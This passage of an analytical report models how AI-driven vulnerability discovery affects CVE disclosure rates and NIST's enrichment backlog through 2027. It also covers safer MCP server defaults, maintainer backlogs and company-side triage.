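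Some future disclosures will come from Anthropic's existing queue of unreported and unchecked findings, which would keep producing new records for months even if every model stopped searching.

The main argument for a slowdown is that old software contains a finite number of flaws. Finding and fixing them reduces the stock:

next month's stock = this month's stock − flaws found and fixed + flaws added

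Suppose that existing software contains 100,000 undiscovered flaws, developers add 2,000 a month, and researchers find 2% of the undiscovered flaws each month. Researchers then find 2,000 a month, and the number left to find stays the same. If better models raise the share to 10%, the monthly total jumps to 10,000. It then falls to about 4,300 after a year and 2,600 after two, and eventually returns to 2,000, because researchers can't keep finding flaws faster than developers add them.

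Under these assumptions, better searching causes a temporary surge in disclosures, and only worse or more plentiful code raises their long-run rate. If AI-assisted programming doubled the number of flaws added, disclosures would eventually settle at 4,000 a month instead of 2,000. The surge could still last for years if each new model finds kinds of flaws that earlier ones missed, because the share found would rise each time. Reported flaws would also remain open to attack until they were fixed.

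To distinguish a temporary surge in reported flaws from a lasting one, researchers could check when each flaw was introduced. If the surge comes mainly from old software, the median age of newly found flaws should fall as the old ones run out. A steady supply of flaws in code less than a year old would suggest that the higher rate will last. The CVE catalogue isn't enough for this check because it gives only publication dates.

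Safer defaults could slow the growth of the attack surface more quickly in agent software than in older software. When the maintainers of MCP's TypeScript SDK turned on protection against DNS rebinding by default, new projects built with the SDK got it automatically. Hosting platforms could likewise require a login for each new server until its developer chooses to make it public. This would do little for servers already running, but many of those are short-lived tests.

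Consolidation could also reduce the number of components. If a company that runs a calendar service offers an official MCP server, users have less reason to choose among dozens of amateur ones. With fewer servers and probably better maintainers, the number of flaws could fall, but a flaw in one of the remaining servers would affect many more people.

If CVE records levelled off, that would not by itself show that software was getting safer. Numbering authorities may reach the limit of what they can publish, and projects may raise their threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability, as curl has done. FIRST's forecasters also expect more "ephemeral software", applications that AI generates for one task and users then discard. Flaws in such programs may never get a CVE number. Tools that agents write for their own brief use would also expand the attack surface but not appear in any registry or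 catalogue.

### Backlogs in 2027

The table below applies four paths for new CVE records to NIST's enrichment work. It assumes that:

- 17,200 records arrive in December 2026, the same as in November.
- NIST continues to select 62% of them for enrichment, as it did in spring 2026.
- NIST completes 3,500 a month in December, its 2025 average.

The last three columns give the change in the queue of selected records during 2027, leaving out those already waiting.

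| Monthly arrivals in 2027 | New records in the year | NIST's output unchanged | Output doubles in 12 months | Output doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve by December | 145,000 | +48,000 | +27,000 | −7,000 |
| Stay the same | 206,000 | +86,000 | +66,000 | +32,000 |
| Rise by 1,300 each month | 308,000 | +149,000 | +128,000 | +95,000 |
| Double every 5 months | 568,000 | +310,000 | +290,000 | +256,000 |

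The queue shrinks in only one of the twelve cases, because selected arrivals start at about three times NIST's output. Even if arrivals stopped growing and output doubled every six months, NIST would not match arrivals until about October 2027, and the queue would keep growing until then. If NIST is already working faster than in 2025, all of these figures are too high. For example, doubling output from a base of 7,000 a month would let NIST keep up with flat arrivals within about eight months.

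The share of records NIST selects for enrichment, 62% here, matters as much as the growth rates. If NIST selected only 20%, it would have about 3,440 records to enrich each month and could keep up without increasing its output. So if the official queue stops growing, the reason could be faster work or narrower selection. Narrower selection would probably exclude many small agent projects first.

The maintainers' backlog can be extrapolated in the same way, though from even less data. If Anthropic's reports to open-source projects and the known patches both continued at their May to November 2026 pace, the number of reported flaws without a known patch would grow from about 4,500 to about 12,000 by the end of 2027. Anthropic could prevent this growth by reporting fewer flaws, but that would leave more of them in its own queue.

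Users may have an easier time than either group. The FIRST forecasters found that software makers were putting more fixes into each release without publishing releases more often. Installing one monthly update takes similar work whether it contains 100 fixes or 1,000, although a larger update may need more testing. The forecasters therefore advise companies to plan for growth in the software they run, not in CVE records. A company that keeps adding agent tools from small projects, each with its own release schedule, would still have more updates to install.

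Companies may also be able to do more triage themselves. Iozzo, a security specialist who spoke to SiliconANGLE in April, said language models were nearly good enough for organisations to prioritise vulnerabilities in their own systems, which would reduce the need for enriched records. Triage capacity would then grow with the number of companies using such models, instead of depending on one agency's staff. But each company would repeat work that a public database does once for everyone, and its model would still need accurate information about which products and versions a flaw affects.
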